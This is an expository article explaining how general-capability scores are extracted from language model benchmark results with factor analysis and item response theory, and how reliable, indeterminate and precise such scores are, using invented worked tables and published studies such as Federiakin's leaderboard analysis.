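# The reliability of general-capability scores extracted from language model benchmarks

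## How a general-capability score is extracted from benchmarks

A general-capability score is a single number that expresses how able a language model is across many kinds of task. Researchers cannot observe this ability directly, so they infer it from test results, often with factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists developed in the early twentieth century to study human intelligence. Test-takers who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and factor analysis attributes this correlation to one unobserved variable, the general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities and not simply to how many abilities someone has. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 29 language models, treating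 each model as a test-taker.

A general factor can be real and strong while the score it gives an individual model is too imprecise for high-stakes decisions. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) found a general factor in a large public set of results. The reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that comes from real differences between models, was 0.579 for one version of the data and 0.789 for another. Federiakin judged that even the higher figure leaves too much error for high-stakes use.

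A high-stakes decision is one about a particular model, such as whether to release it, restrict it or place it in a legal category, where an error would have serious consequences. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already provides for one such decision. It places a general-purpose model in the "systemic risk" class if the model has "high impact capabilities", and lists benchmarks among the tools for judging that (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

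A factor can be strong even when individual models' scores on it are imprecise. Researchers estimate the factor's strength from correlations between benchmarks across hundreds or thousands of models, but they estimate each model's score from only that model's handful of results. Adding a thousand other models to the study improves the estimates of how the benchmarks relate to each other, but it does not make any one model's results less noisy.

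### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. One of the best known, MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US foreign policy. A model's MMLU score is usually the percentage of questions it answers correctly. A leaderboard is a public table that lists models' scores on a chosen set of benchmarks and ranks the models, typically by average score. Federiakin studied a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models.

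A leaderboard summarizes a larger table, which the Stanford AIMS Lab's online textbook on AI measurement calls the response matrix. This matrix has one row per model, one column per question or task, and a result in each cell. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes how leaderboards reduce thousands of these results to a few benchmark scores, then combine those into one composite. This is convenient, but it assumes that the benchmarks are comparable indicators of a smaller set of underlying capabilities, and leaderboards rarely check that assumption. Factor analysis states the assumption as an explicit model that can be tested against data.

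### The one-factor model

For each language model and each benchmark, the one-factor model has the form

score = benchmark mean + loading × ability + residual

The benchmark mean is the average score across the models in the study, so it reflects how easy the benchmark is. Ability is a model's position on the general factor. It has no natural units, so analysts set its scale by convention, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the models studied. The loading is how many points the expected score rises when ability rises by one unit. The residual is the difference between a model's actual score and the score predicted from its ability.

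If a benchmark has a mean of 50 and a loading of 9, a model of ability 1 should score about 59. If it scores 63, its residual is +4.

That residual includes the effects of wrong answer keys and lucky guesses, but also any lasting strength that the other benchmarks do not share, so not all of it is noise in the everyday sense. For example, a language model trained heavily on competition mathematics may consistently beat its predicted score on a mathematics benchmark. That surplus provides no information about the general factor, so the one-factor model still counts it as residual.

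Analysts can simplify the arithmetic by standardising the scores, which means subtracting each benchmark's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every benchmark then has a variance of 1. The general factor explains a part of this equal to the squared loading, and the rest is residual variance. The residual variance is therefore 0.19 for a loading of 0.9 and 0.75 for a loading of 0.5.

Analysts also assume that the residuals on different benchmarks are uncorrelated. Any correlation between two benchmarks then comes from the general factor and equals the product of their loadings. This assumption can fail, for example when two benchmarks both contain mathematics questions and so share something beyond general ability. Analysts can then let those two residuals correlate or add a narrower factor.

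### From a table to loadings

The following scores are invented. Six models have taken three benchmarks, and each benchmark has a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 64 | 84 | 74.0 |
| B | 70 | 52 | 60 | 60.7 |
| C | 62 | 60 | 80 | 67.3 |
| D | 58 | 40 | 72 | 56.7 |
| E | 50 | 48 | 56 | 51.3 |
| F | 46 | 36 | 68 | 50.0 |
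| Mean | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60.0 |

The columns rise and fall together, though not in lockstep. Knowledge correlates with reasoning at 0.787 and with instruction following at 0.467; reasoning correlates with instruction following at 0.520. Each of these numbers is a product of two loadings, so three correlations are enough to recover three loadings. To get the loading for reasoning, multiply the two correlations that involve reasoning and divide by the one that does not: 0.787 × 0.520 / 0.467 = 0.877. The other two loadings cancel, which leaves the square of the reasoning loading, and the square root is 0.94. The same steps give the rest. (The last column below uses unrounded values.)

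| Benchmark | Loading | Residual variance | Loading ÷ residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.84 | 0.29 | 2.86 |
| Reasoning | 0.94 | 0.12 | 7.59 |
| Instruction following | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Reasoning has the highest loading because it agrees best with the other two columns. Nobody told the procedure that reasoning matters more.

Real studies need far more than six models, because correlations computed from so few are mostly luck. They also tend to use more than three benchmarks, and with that many, no set of loadings reproduces every correlation exactly. Software searches for the set that comes closest, and the smaller the remaining mismatch, the better a single factor describes the data.

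These calculations don't establish what the factor is. Kearns argues that in language models it can easily become a proxy for model size, because larger models do better on most tasks.

### From one row to a factor score

With the loadings in hand, an analyst can estimate the ability of a single model from its row. The estimate is the factor score. In the version that Federiakin uses, each standardised score gets a weight equal to the benchmark's loading divided by its residual variance:

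factor score = sum of (loading ÷ residual variance × standardised score) ÷ (1 + sum of (loading² ÷ residual variance))

Model D is 0.2 standard deviations below the mean on knowledge, 1.0 below on reasoning and 0.2 above on instruction following. Its weighted sum is 2.86 × (−0.2) + 7.59 × (−1.0) + 0.80 × 0.2, or about −8.00. The second sum in the formula is 9.95, so the divisor is 1 + 9.95 = 10.95 and the factor score is −8.00 / 10.95, or about −0.73.

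The 1 in the divisor pulls the result towards the average. Without it, D would get −0.80. The pull is there because most models are fairly near the middle of the population, so an extreme set of scores is probably due partly to residuals, and the best guess is a little less extreme than the raw evidence. With three good benchmarks the pull is slight. If the benchmarks had low loadings, the second sum would be small compared with the 1, and every model's factor score would be close to zero.

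On the plain average, model D beats model E by more than five points, but on the factor score E is ahead, at −0.50 against D's −0.73. D owes its lead on the average to instruction following, where it scored 72 against E's 56. Instruction following makes up a third of the average but only 7% of the factor score's weight, while reasoning, where E is ahead, has 67% of that weight. The factor score is the better guide to whatever the three benchmarks have in common, but it gives no reason to prefer E for work that mainly requires following instructions.

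Psychometricians, who specialize in measuring mental traits, disagree about how much the weighting matters in practice. McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, treat a plain sum as a factor model with extra constraints. In the formula above, the weights are equal only if every benchmark has the same ratio of loading to residual variance. They point to two people with identical totals but considerably different factor scores. A reply, *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, objects that factor scores are not automatically better, because the loadings, and therefore the weights, vary from sample to sample. The health-research primer *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* holds that the choice generally makes little difference. That is plausible when loadings are similar, but less so when they are as uneven as in the invented table. The objection about shifting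 weights applies with some force to leaderboards, where the set of models keeps changing.

Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the total variation as possible. Kearns stresses that, unlike factor analysis, this method has no separate term for error, so variation peculiar to one benchmark can enter the summary score. Factor analysis sets that variation aside as residual, which makes it possible to assess how reliable the resulting score is.

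### Item response theory

Item response theory does for single questions what the one-factor model does for whole benchmarks. A single answer is right or wrong, so a straight line no longer fits, and the theory models the chance of a correct answer instead. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, that chance depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

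When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73%.

The two-parameter version multiplies the gap between a model's ability and a question's difficulty by the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models. With a discrimination of 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* describes the loading in a factor model as "the linear cousin" of discrimination. A three-parameter version adds a floor for guessing, around 25% on a question with four options.

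Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* gives a proof that, under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information a set of responses holds about ability, so it makes no difference which questions a language model got right. This is no longer true when questions differ in discrimination, and a weighted total then has to replace the plain count. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy therefore assumes, usually implicitly, that all its questions are equally discriminating.

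Evaluators already use such models widely. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating capabilities, ranking systems, selecting informative questions and checking benchmark quality among their uses. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses related models to estimate how difficult individual questions are.

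Item response theory is awkward to apply to benchmark data. Jiang and colleagues note that benchmarks have few test-takers and many questions, unlike human exams, and that the models' abilities may form clusters. The Rasch model needs at least one parameter per question, and MMLU alone has more questions than most studies have models. Federiakin avoids the problem by analysing each benchmark's average score, and so uses factor analysis instead of item response theory.

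### What one unit of ability means

Ability is scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the models studied, so both the zero and the unit depend on which models are included. An ability of 0 means average for that group, not a lack of ability. A model's score can fall only because stronger models have joined the leaderboard. Ratios of scores are not meaningful, so a score of 2 does not indicate twice the ability of a score of 1.

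The unit also changes with the spread of the models' abilities. In the invented table, one unit of ability corresponds to about 9.4 points on the reasoning benchmark. If an analyst repeated the exercise on models whose abilities were half as spread out, one unit would correspond to about 4.7 points. Two models that had been one unit apart would then be two units apart, although neither had changed, and any error stated in these units would also double.

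The reference population is usually clear for human tests, such as adults in a country or pupils of a certain age, but much less clear for language models. Kearns doubts that a "population" of models is a sound idea, partly because developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and partly because the field changes so fast. Hardy and colleagues add that leaderboard entries are not independent. Many are further-trained, merged or compressed copies of a few base models, so a popular base model can enter the calculation hundreds of times. The average and spread that define the scale therefore depend partly on which models people chose to upload.

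## What reliability means for a factor score

Reliability, the share of score variance that comes from real differences between models, is a ratio:

reliability = real variance ÷ (real variance + error variance)

Suppose that differences in general ability give models' scores a variance of 4, and that errors add a variance of 1. The reliability is then 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80. Reliability ranges from 0, when the scores contain only error, to 1, when they contain none.

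Like the unit of ability, reliability depends on the group of models as well as on the test. If the same test were given to models whose abilities were half as spread out, the real variance would fall from 4 to 1, because variance is proportional to the square of the spread. The error variance would stay at 1, so reliability would drop to 0.50, even though the test measured each model as precisely as before. A reliability figure therefore means little unless we know which models it covers.

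Deciding what belongs under "error" is harder, because it depends on what someone wants to conclude from the scores.

### What counts as error

If a team tests the same ten language models twice, the top two may swap places even though neither has changed. Stanford AIMS Lab traces such changes to four main sources. The wording and layout of the prompt can favour one model over another. A model that picks its words partly at random may answer differently each time. Human or AI judges disagree about open-ended answers. The questions are only a sample of those that the benchmark's makers could have written.

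On a long benchmark, the last of these sources is tiny. If MMLU's 15,908 questions were replaced with a new set of similar ones, the score of a model that gets about half of them right would typically change by only 0.4 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 15,908). Shorter benchmarks are noisier. For GPQA, which has 448 graduate-level science questions, the same calculation gives 2.4 points.

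Federiakin reports reliabilities of only 0.579 and 0.789, although several of the six benchmarks have thousands of questions. Federiakin also concludes from the length of benchmarks that "reliability of measurement is generally not a concern in this domain". These statements can both be true because they concern different errors.

In Federiakin's analysis of an older version of the leaderboard, which included MMLU, models' MMLU scores typically differed by 6.4 points from the values that the general factor predicted, about sixteen times what the selection of questions can account for. Most of this gap probably has lasting causes, such as unusually broad factual knowledge, a good fit with the prompt format or training on similar material, and would reappear with a fresh set of MMLU questions. The score measures how well models answer MMLU-type questions with almost no question-sampling error,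 but about 16% of its variance is error when it is used to measure the general factor.

The reliability of a factor score depends on how much the score would change if someone replaced the benchmarks with others that measure general ability equally well. That change could be large, even though rerunning all the benchmarks on a leaderboard would probably give nearly the same scores.

Whether benchmark-specific skill counts as error depends on how the score is used. A company that wants a model for tasks very like those on the leaderboard has good reason to care about that skill. But a claim about general capability is supposed to hold beyond the six benchmarks tested, so skill specific to one of them should be treated as error.

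### Splitting error by source

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, assigns a separate variance to each source of error. It treats the questions, benchmarks or judges in a study as samples from a larger set, and estimates how well the results would carry over to the rest of that set.

For models that take several benchmarks of equal length, a simple version is

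error variance of the average = (model-by-benchmark variance ÷ number of benchmarks) + (question-level variance ÷ total number of questions)

Model-by-benchmark variance comes from models' lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks. Question-level variance covers everything specific to a model's answer to one question, including luck. The formula omits benchmark difficulty because a hard benchmark lowers every model's score and so doesn't affect comparisons between them. Difficulty would matter if models had to reach a fixed pass mark.

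In the following invented example, general ability has a variance of 1, model-by-benchmark variance is 1.5 and question-level variance is 20.

| Benchmarks | Questions in each | Error from benchmarks | Error from questions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.0033 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.250 | 0.0003 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.125 | 0.0033 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 250 | 0.063 | 0.0033 | 0.94 |

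Using ten times as many questions makes no visible difference to reliability. Spreading the original 6,000 questions over twice as many benchmarks halves the error from benchmarks and raises reliability to 0.89. Stanford AIMS Lab calls this kind of planning a D-study (for "decision") and applies it to judges too. If judges disagree strongly about how good particular models are, adding judges helps more than writing more questions.

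An evaluator needs repeated measurements to estimate the variances used in planning. With one attempt per question, nobody can distinguish a model's ability on that particular question from a lucky guess. Public leaderboards have a similar problem at the level of whole benchmarks, because they typically give one score per model and benchmark. Separating a model's lasting skill on a benchmark from noise would take repeated runs or the results for individual questions.

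### Alpha, omega and factor-score reliability

Once a factor analysis has supplied loadings and residual variances, the reliability of any combination of the scores follows from them. The simplest combination is a plain sum (or an average, which has the same reliability). Adding up the standardized scores in the one-factor model gives

sum = (sum of loadings) × ability + (sum of residuals)

Ability has a variance of 1, so the first part has a variance equal to the squared sum of the loadings. The residuals are uncorrelated, so their variances simply add. The share that comes from ability is

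omega = (sum of loadings)² ÷ [(sum of loadings)² + sum of residual variances]

This coefficient is named after the psychometrician Roderick McDonald. Its formula squares the sum of the loadings but adds the residual variances without squaring them, so each additional test of similar quality adds more to the real variance than to the error.

Take four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

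| Test | Loading | Residual variance | Loading² ÷ residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 4.26 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 1.70 | 7.56 |

Omega is 3.0² ÷ (3.0² + 1.70) = 9.00 ÷ 10.70, or 0.841.

Cronbach's alpha is an older estimate of the same quantity that needs no factor analysis. The 9.00 in omega's numerator is the sum of sixteen products, one for each way of pairing the four loadings, including each loading with itself. Twelve of those products are correlations between different tests, which an analyst can observe directly. The other four are squared loadings, which the raw correlations do not show. Alpha fills the four gaps with the average of the other twelve. That average is 0.558 here, so the numerator becomes 16 × 0.558 = 8.93, and alpha is 8.93 ÷ 10.70 = 0.835. Textbooks usually print an equivalent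 formula, in which k is the number of tests:

alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the tests' variances ÷ variance of the sum)

Filling the gaps this way is exact if all the loadings are equal. If they differ, the average squared loading is larger than the average product of two different loadings, so alpha is too low. The shortfall is trivial in this example but can be larger in others. Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, simulated ten-item tests with a true reliability of 0.9, and alpha averaged 0.828. Adding an estimate of the variance of the loadings to the numerator raised the average to 0.887.

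A factor score is a weighted sum, so neither coefficient describes it. For any set of weights, the reliability is

(sum of weight × loading)² ÷ [(sum of weight × loading)² + sum of weight² × residual variance]

The factor score uses loading ÷ residual variance as the weight. Put that into the expression and both sums inside it turn into the same thing, the sum of loading² ÷ residual variance, which is 7.56 in the table. The expression then simplifies to

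factor-score reliability = 7.56² ÷ (7.56² + 7.56) = 7.56 ÷ 8.56 = 0.883

This is also the squared correlation between the factor score and the factor. Oklahoma State University's *Resources for Computing and Evaluating Factor Scores*, a companion page to a 2001 paper by the psychologist James Grice, lists this weighting as the one that maximizes that correlation. Baker proves that the squared correlation is never lower than omega. The two are equal only if the weights are equal, in which case the factor score is a rescaled plain sum.

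The gain from 0.841 to 0.883 cuts the error share of the variance by about a quarter, from 15.9% to 11.7%. A plain sum would need about 43% more tests of the same quality to reach 0.883. The gain is larger when the loadings are more uneven. In the invented table of models A to F, where the loadings are 0.84, 0.94 and 0.56, the plain average has a reliability of 0.83 and the factor score has a reliability of 0.91.

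Pulling factor scores towards the average does not affect their reliability, because it multiplies every model's score by the same number. *Reliability estimates for three factor score predictors* (2016) shows that three standard scoring methods have equal reliability when each test loads on only one factor.

| Coefficient | Score it describes | Conditions | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
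| Alpha | Plain sum or average | Equal loadings; too low otherwise | 0.835 |
| Omega | Plain sum or average | One factor, uncorrelated residuals | 0.841 |
| Factor-score reliability | Weighted factor score | As for omega, with accurately known loadings | 0.883 |

The names of these coefficients vary, so it is easy to attach one to the wrong score. *Finite Sample Behavior of Maximal Reliability* uses "composite reliability" for the plain sum and "maximal reliability", or Hancock's H, for the weighted score. The name "Hancock's H" comes from a 2001 chapter by Gregory Hancock and Ralph Mueller. The manual page *hancock*, which documents a statistical software function, cites that chapter for the calculation. Omega, the coefficient for a plain sum, is the right one for a leaderboard that ranks models by their average score. Quoting omega for a factor score usually understates its reliability,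 and quoting H for an average usually overstates it.

A weakness of factor-score reliability is that a single benchmark can largely determine it. A benchmark with a loading of 0.98 contributes 24.3 to the sum of loading² ÷ residual variance, which is enough for a reliability of 0.96 without any other benchmarks. The factor score is then little more than that benchmark's score. The contribution is also very sensitive to errors in the estimated loading, because the residual variance is only 0.04. If the true loading were 0.95, the same benchmark would contribute only 9.3.

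All of these coefficients are averages over a group of models, and scores can be much less precise for models at the top of the range.

### Narrower factors and hierarchical omega

Where several benchmarks share a narrower factor, such as mathematical skill, omega in its broad form counts that factor as real variance, because it is not random. But it is not general ability, so hierarchical omega keeps only the general factor in the numerator:

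hierarchical omega = variance of the sum from the general factor ÷ total variance of the sum

Suppose six tests all load 0.8 on the general factor, and three of them also load 0.4 on a narrower mathematics factor. The general factor contributes (6 × 0.8)² = 23.04 to the variance of the sum, and the mathematics factor contributes (3 × 0.4)² = 1.44. The residual variance is 0.20 for each mathematics test and 0.36 for each of the others, which adds 1.68 and brings the total variance to 26.16.

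Omega is (23.04 + 1.44) ÷ 26.16 = 0.94. Hierarchical omega is 23.04 ÷ 26.16 = 0.88, which is the relevant figure for a claim about general capability. Alpha for these tests is 0.92. Alpha tends to be too low when there is only one factor, but when there are others, as here, it can overstate how well a sum measures the general factor.

More tests of the same kinds would not close the gap. With sixty tests, thirty of them mathematical, omega rises to 0.99, but hierarchical omega reaches only 0.93 and would not exceed 0.94 however many more tests were added in these proportions. Adding tests averages out the residuals but not the mathematics factor. Someone building a general-capability score would do better to add tests that aren't mathematical.

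### Factor indeterminacy

Even if we knew the loadings perfectly, the test scores would not determine each model's ability. Four tests give four equations per model, but each model has five unknowns (its ability and its four residuals), so infinitely many sets of abilities satisfy the equations.

*Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression* splits a true factor value into a determinate part, which the test scores fix, and an indeterminate part. Call the factor-score reliability ρ. If ability has a variance of 1, then the determinate part, which is the factor score itself, has a variance of ρ. The remainder has a variance of 1 − ρ and is uncorrelated with all of the test scores. Nothing in the data gives its sign, so an analyst can reverse it for every model at once and get a second set of abilities that fits exactly as well:

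- first set: factor score + remainder
- second set: factor score − remainder

The factor score contributes ρ to the correlation between the two sets, and the reversed remainder subtracts 1 − ρ. The correlation is therefore 2ρ − 1, the lowest possible between any two admissible sets.

For the four tests with a factor-score reliability of 0.883, two sets of true values that both fit the results perfectly could have a correlation as low as 0.77. At that correlation, a model's position in the two sets would typically differ by 0.68 standard deviations. Ward's *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* gives a more extreme case. Two tests that correlate at 1/3 have a combined reliability of 0.5, so two such sets may be uncorrelated.

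Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, credits the statistician E. B. Wilson with noticing this problem almost a century ago and complains that few textbooks mention it. Personality Project's *Factor Score Indeterminacy estimates*, the manual page for a program that calculates the squared correlation between factor scores and factors, calls the imperfect correlation "a dirty little secret of factor analysis". The minimum correlation dates to Louis Guttman's work in 1955, and *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) calls it the Guttman criterion.

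McDonald and Ward disagree about how much this indeterminacy matters. McDonald argued, in Ward's summary, that factors are "unique but unknown". On this view, each model has one true ability, the alternative sets of scores are possibilities the data cannot rule out, and 2ρ − 1 dramatically restates the uncertainty that ρ already describes. Ward takes what he calls a strictly mathematical view, that a system with more unknowns than equations does not define its unknowns.

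McDonald's reading is enough for most purposes, but it assumes that everyone agrees what the factor is. Human intelligence researchers can appeal to a century of tests. Two teams studying language models could start from the same six benchmarks, each add different benchmarks that fit the one-factor model, and arrive at different general factors. If the reliability of the original six-benchmark score was 0.9, the two factors would correlate at 0.8 or more. If it was 0.6, the correlation could be as low as 0.2, and "general capability" would depend heavily on which benchmarks each team added.

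### When a high coefficient is misleading

All of the formulas above assume that the factor model is right, and they return a number even when it is wrong. For example, ten tests might form two groups of five, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0 between the groups. These tests would measure two unrelated abilities, with no general factor, yet alpha would be 0.85.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave a 60-item human personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They prompted each model to answer as 100 different personas and analysed the answers as if they came from 100 people. Alpha and hierarchical omega ranged from 0.70 to 0.96, which most researchers would accept.

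The factor models behind those coefficients fitted badly. Sühr and colleagues required a comparative fit index of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but the single-factor models scored between 0.47 and 0.78. Llama 2 had the highest reliability coefficients of the three language models, yet its fit index in the same condition was only 0.49. On another questionnaire, the language models tended to agree with statements whatever their content, sometimes endorsing both introversion and extraversion. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the coefficients are not meaningful measures of reliability.

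That verdict is a little strict if it rests on the single-factor fit alone, because human answers reached 0.79 on the same index. But splitting each trait into three narrower ones, as the questionnaire's designers intended, raised the human figure to 0.90 and lowered GPT-4's to between 0.50 and 0.55. GPT-4's answers lacked the structure that makes the questionnaire interpretable when people take it. The study concerned personality and used personas of one model rather than many models, so it doesn't estimate how reliable capability scores are. It does give a good reason to check a factor model's fit before quoting any reliability coefficient from it.

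Bias is a separate problem that can occur even when the fit is good. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but always wrong. Similarly, if training on the test questions raised every model's average on a leaderboard by ten points, the differences between models would stay the same, and so would the reliability.

Reliability can go up when some developers train heavily on test questions and others don't. Suppose ability contributes a variance of 1 to each of four benchmark scores, and each score also has a residual variance of 1. Omega for their sum is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80. Now suppose the difference in training adds a variance of 0.5 to each score, and this variance is common to all four benchmarks and unrelated to ability. Factor analysis cannot separate this shared advantage from ability, so omega rises to 24 ÷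 28 = 0.86, while the share of the variance that comes from ability falls to 16 ÷ 28 = 0.57.

Psychometricians call this a failure of validity, meaning that the score doesn't measure what its users think it measures. High reliability is necessary for validity but cannot establish it, so a reliable score may still be contaminated. To detect contamination, Stanford AIMS Lab recommends keeping a private set of questions and comparing each model's results on it with its results on the public ones.

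## How the standard error shrinks as reliability rises

Reliability describes a whole group of models, but a decision about one model depends on the likely error in that model's score. The standard error is the typical size of that error, and it can be calculated from reliability in one step.

With ability scaled to a variance of 1, the part of it that the factor score leaves undetermined has a variance of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the factor-score reliability. The standard error is the square root of that variance:

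standard error = √(1 − ρ)

Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares (2024), in *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective*, work through an example with three tests whose loadings are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The factor-score reliability is 0.58, so the standard error is √0.42, or 0.65 standard deviations of ability. The formula also works for a plain sum of the test scores, with omega as ρ, if the analyst pulls the sum towards the average in the same way. Omega is 0.51 here, so the error is slightly larger, at 0.70.

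The factor model gives every language model the same standard error. Federiakin calculates it from the loadings and residual variances, without using the model's own score:

standard error² = 1 ÷ (1 + sum of (loading² ÷ residual variance))

(Federiakin prints this formula twice, once with a minus sign in place of the plus, which is an error.) For the four tests with loadings from 0.9 to 0.6, the sum was 7.56, so the standard error is √(1 ÷ 8.56), or 0.34.

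Some test designers fix the standard error in advance and let the test length vary. *EuleApp©* describes a literacy test that ends once the standard error falls below 0.447, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.80. Half of the simulated tests ended within 21 questions, but a tenth needed more than 54.

### Estimates that are not pulled towards the average

Dividing a factor score by ρ undoes the pull towards the average but also magnifies the noise. Baker shows that the error variance becomes (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ, so the standard error is √((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ). At a reliability of 0.79, the standard error is 0.52, compared with 0.46 for the undivided factor score. At a reliability of 0.58, it is 0.85, compared with 0.65.

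The classical formula, which is much older than factor-score software, gives the error in the units of the test:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − ρ)

Stanford AIMS Lab applies the standard error formula to a benchmark on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error is 1.58 points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.2 points either side of a model's score.

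This formula belongs to the estimate without the pull, although it looks like the one for the factor score. The 5 points include error, so the standard deviation of the models' true scores is only 5 × √0.90, or 4.74 points. Dividing 1.58 by 4.74 gives 0.33, which equals √(0.10 ÷ 0.90). *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* (van der Ark, Emons and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching formula for a score that has the pull, and the result here is 1.50 points.

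| Estimate | Error in standard deviations of ability | Error in test units | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulled towards the average | √(1 − ρ) | standard deviation of scores × √(ρ(1 − ρ)) | 0.32, or 1.50 points |
| Not pulled | √((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ) | standard deviation of scores × √(1 − ρ) | 0.33, or 1.58 points |

As van der Ark and colleagues explain, the error without the pull describes how widely observed scores vary among test-takers with the same true score. The error with the pull describes how widely true scores vary among test-takers with the same observed score. Someone making a decision about a language model knows its score and wants to know its ability, so they need the error with the pull.

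Pulling scores toward the mean also corrects for the luck in extreme scores, which can be considerable. *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* gives the correlation between unadjusted scores and their errors as √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the reliability. At a reliability of 0.79, this correlation is 0.46.

But the pull can also mislead, because at a reliability of 0.79 a model whose true ability is 2 gets an average factor score of only 1.58. By the same formulas, the factor score has a smaller typical error than the unpulled estimate for models within about 1.5 standard deviations of the mean, and a larger one for models further out. The factor score also depends on the comparison group, since it is pulled towards that group's average. A new model from a leading developer may have little in common with the modified copies that fill a leaderboard, and there is no good reason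 to pull its score towards theirs. The unpulled estimate is safer for such a model, while the factor score is better for one that resembles the rest of the group. Above a reliability of 0.90, the choice barely affects the standard error.

Item response theory has the same two versions, which are easily confused. *Procedures to Develop a Computerized Adaptive Testing to Advance the Measurement* gives reliability as 1 − (1 ÷ test information). This matches the factor-score formula only if the information includes the 1 that comes from knowing the population. If the information comes from the questions alone, the matching formula is information ÷ (information + 1). The two formulas give 0.90 and 0.91 when the information is 10, but 0 and 0.50 when it is 1.

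### From 0.58 to 0.99

The table below uses the factor-score formula. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The last column gives that interval in percentiles for a model with an average factor score, assuming abilities follow a bell curve. The first two rows use the reliabilities Federiakin reported for the Hugging Face leaderboard.

| Reliability | Standard error | 95% half-width | Range for an average score |
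|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.65 | 1.27 | 10th to 90th percentile |
| 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 18th to 82nd |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 27th to 73rd |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 33rd to 67th |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 42nd to 58th |

Even with a reliability of 0.79, a model with an average score could plausibly be better than four-fifths of the group or worse than four-fifths of it. The standard error would be 1 with no test results, so six benchmarks with this reliability remove only slightly more than half of the uncertainty.

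The standard error is proportional to the square root of the unreliable share of the variance. Raising reliability from 0.58 to 0.79 halves that share, from 0.42 to 0.21, but reduces the standard error by only 29%. To halve the standard error, the unreliable share must fall to a quarter. Starting from a reliability of 0.79, that means cutting the share from 0.21 to about 0.05, which is a reliability of about 0.95.

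The square root also makes small differences in reliability matter more near the top of the scale. Raising reliability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the standard error by more than two-thirds.

### Comparing two models

Both scores in a comparison contain errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times the standard error of one score. At a reliability of 0.79, the standard error of the difference is 0.65 standard deviations, so two models must differ by 1.96 × 0.65, or about 1.3 standard deviations, for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

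Few pairs of models are that far apart. The next table shows what share of pairs would be if models were drawn at random from a normal distribution. The last column gives the chance that the better of two random test-takers gets the higher score, using a formula from Baker, ½ + arcsin(√ρ) ÷ π.

| Reliability | Smallest clear difference | Pairs at least that far apart | Better model scores higher |
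|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 1.80 | 10% | 78% |
| 0.79 | 1.27 | 31% | 85% |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 51% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | 65% | 93% |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 84% | 97% |

At a reliability of 0.79, a leaderboard ranks 85% of model pairs correctly, but fewer than a third of pairs have scores far enough apart for us to be confident in their order.

Checking whether two models' error bars overlap is an unreliable way to judge whether their scores differ. At a reliability of 0.79, a difference of 1.27 is significant at the 5% level, but the models' 95% intervals stop overlapping only when their scores are 1.80 apart, which is a much stricter test. The error bars in Federiakin's charts extend one standard error either way and stop overlapping at a difference of 0.92, which is too lenient.

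The errors in two models' scores may be correlated. Two modified copies of the same base model probably share many of its peculiar strengths and weaknesses, and shared errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the smallest clear difference at a reliability of 0.79 falls from 1.27 to 0.90. Comparisons within a model family can therefore be more precise than comparisons between families.

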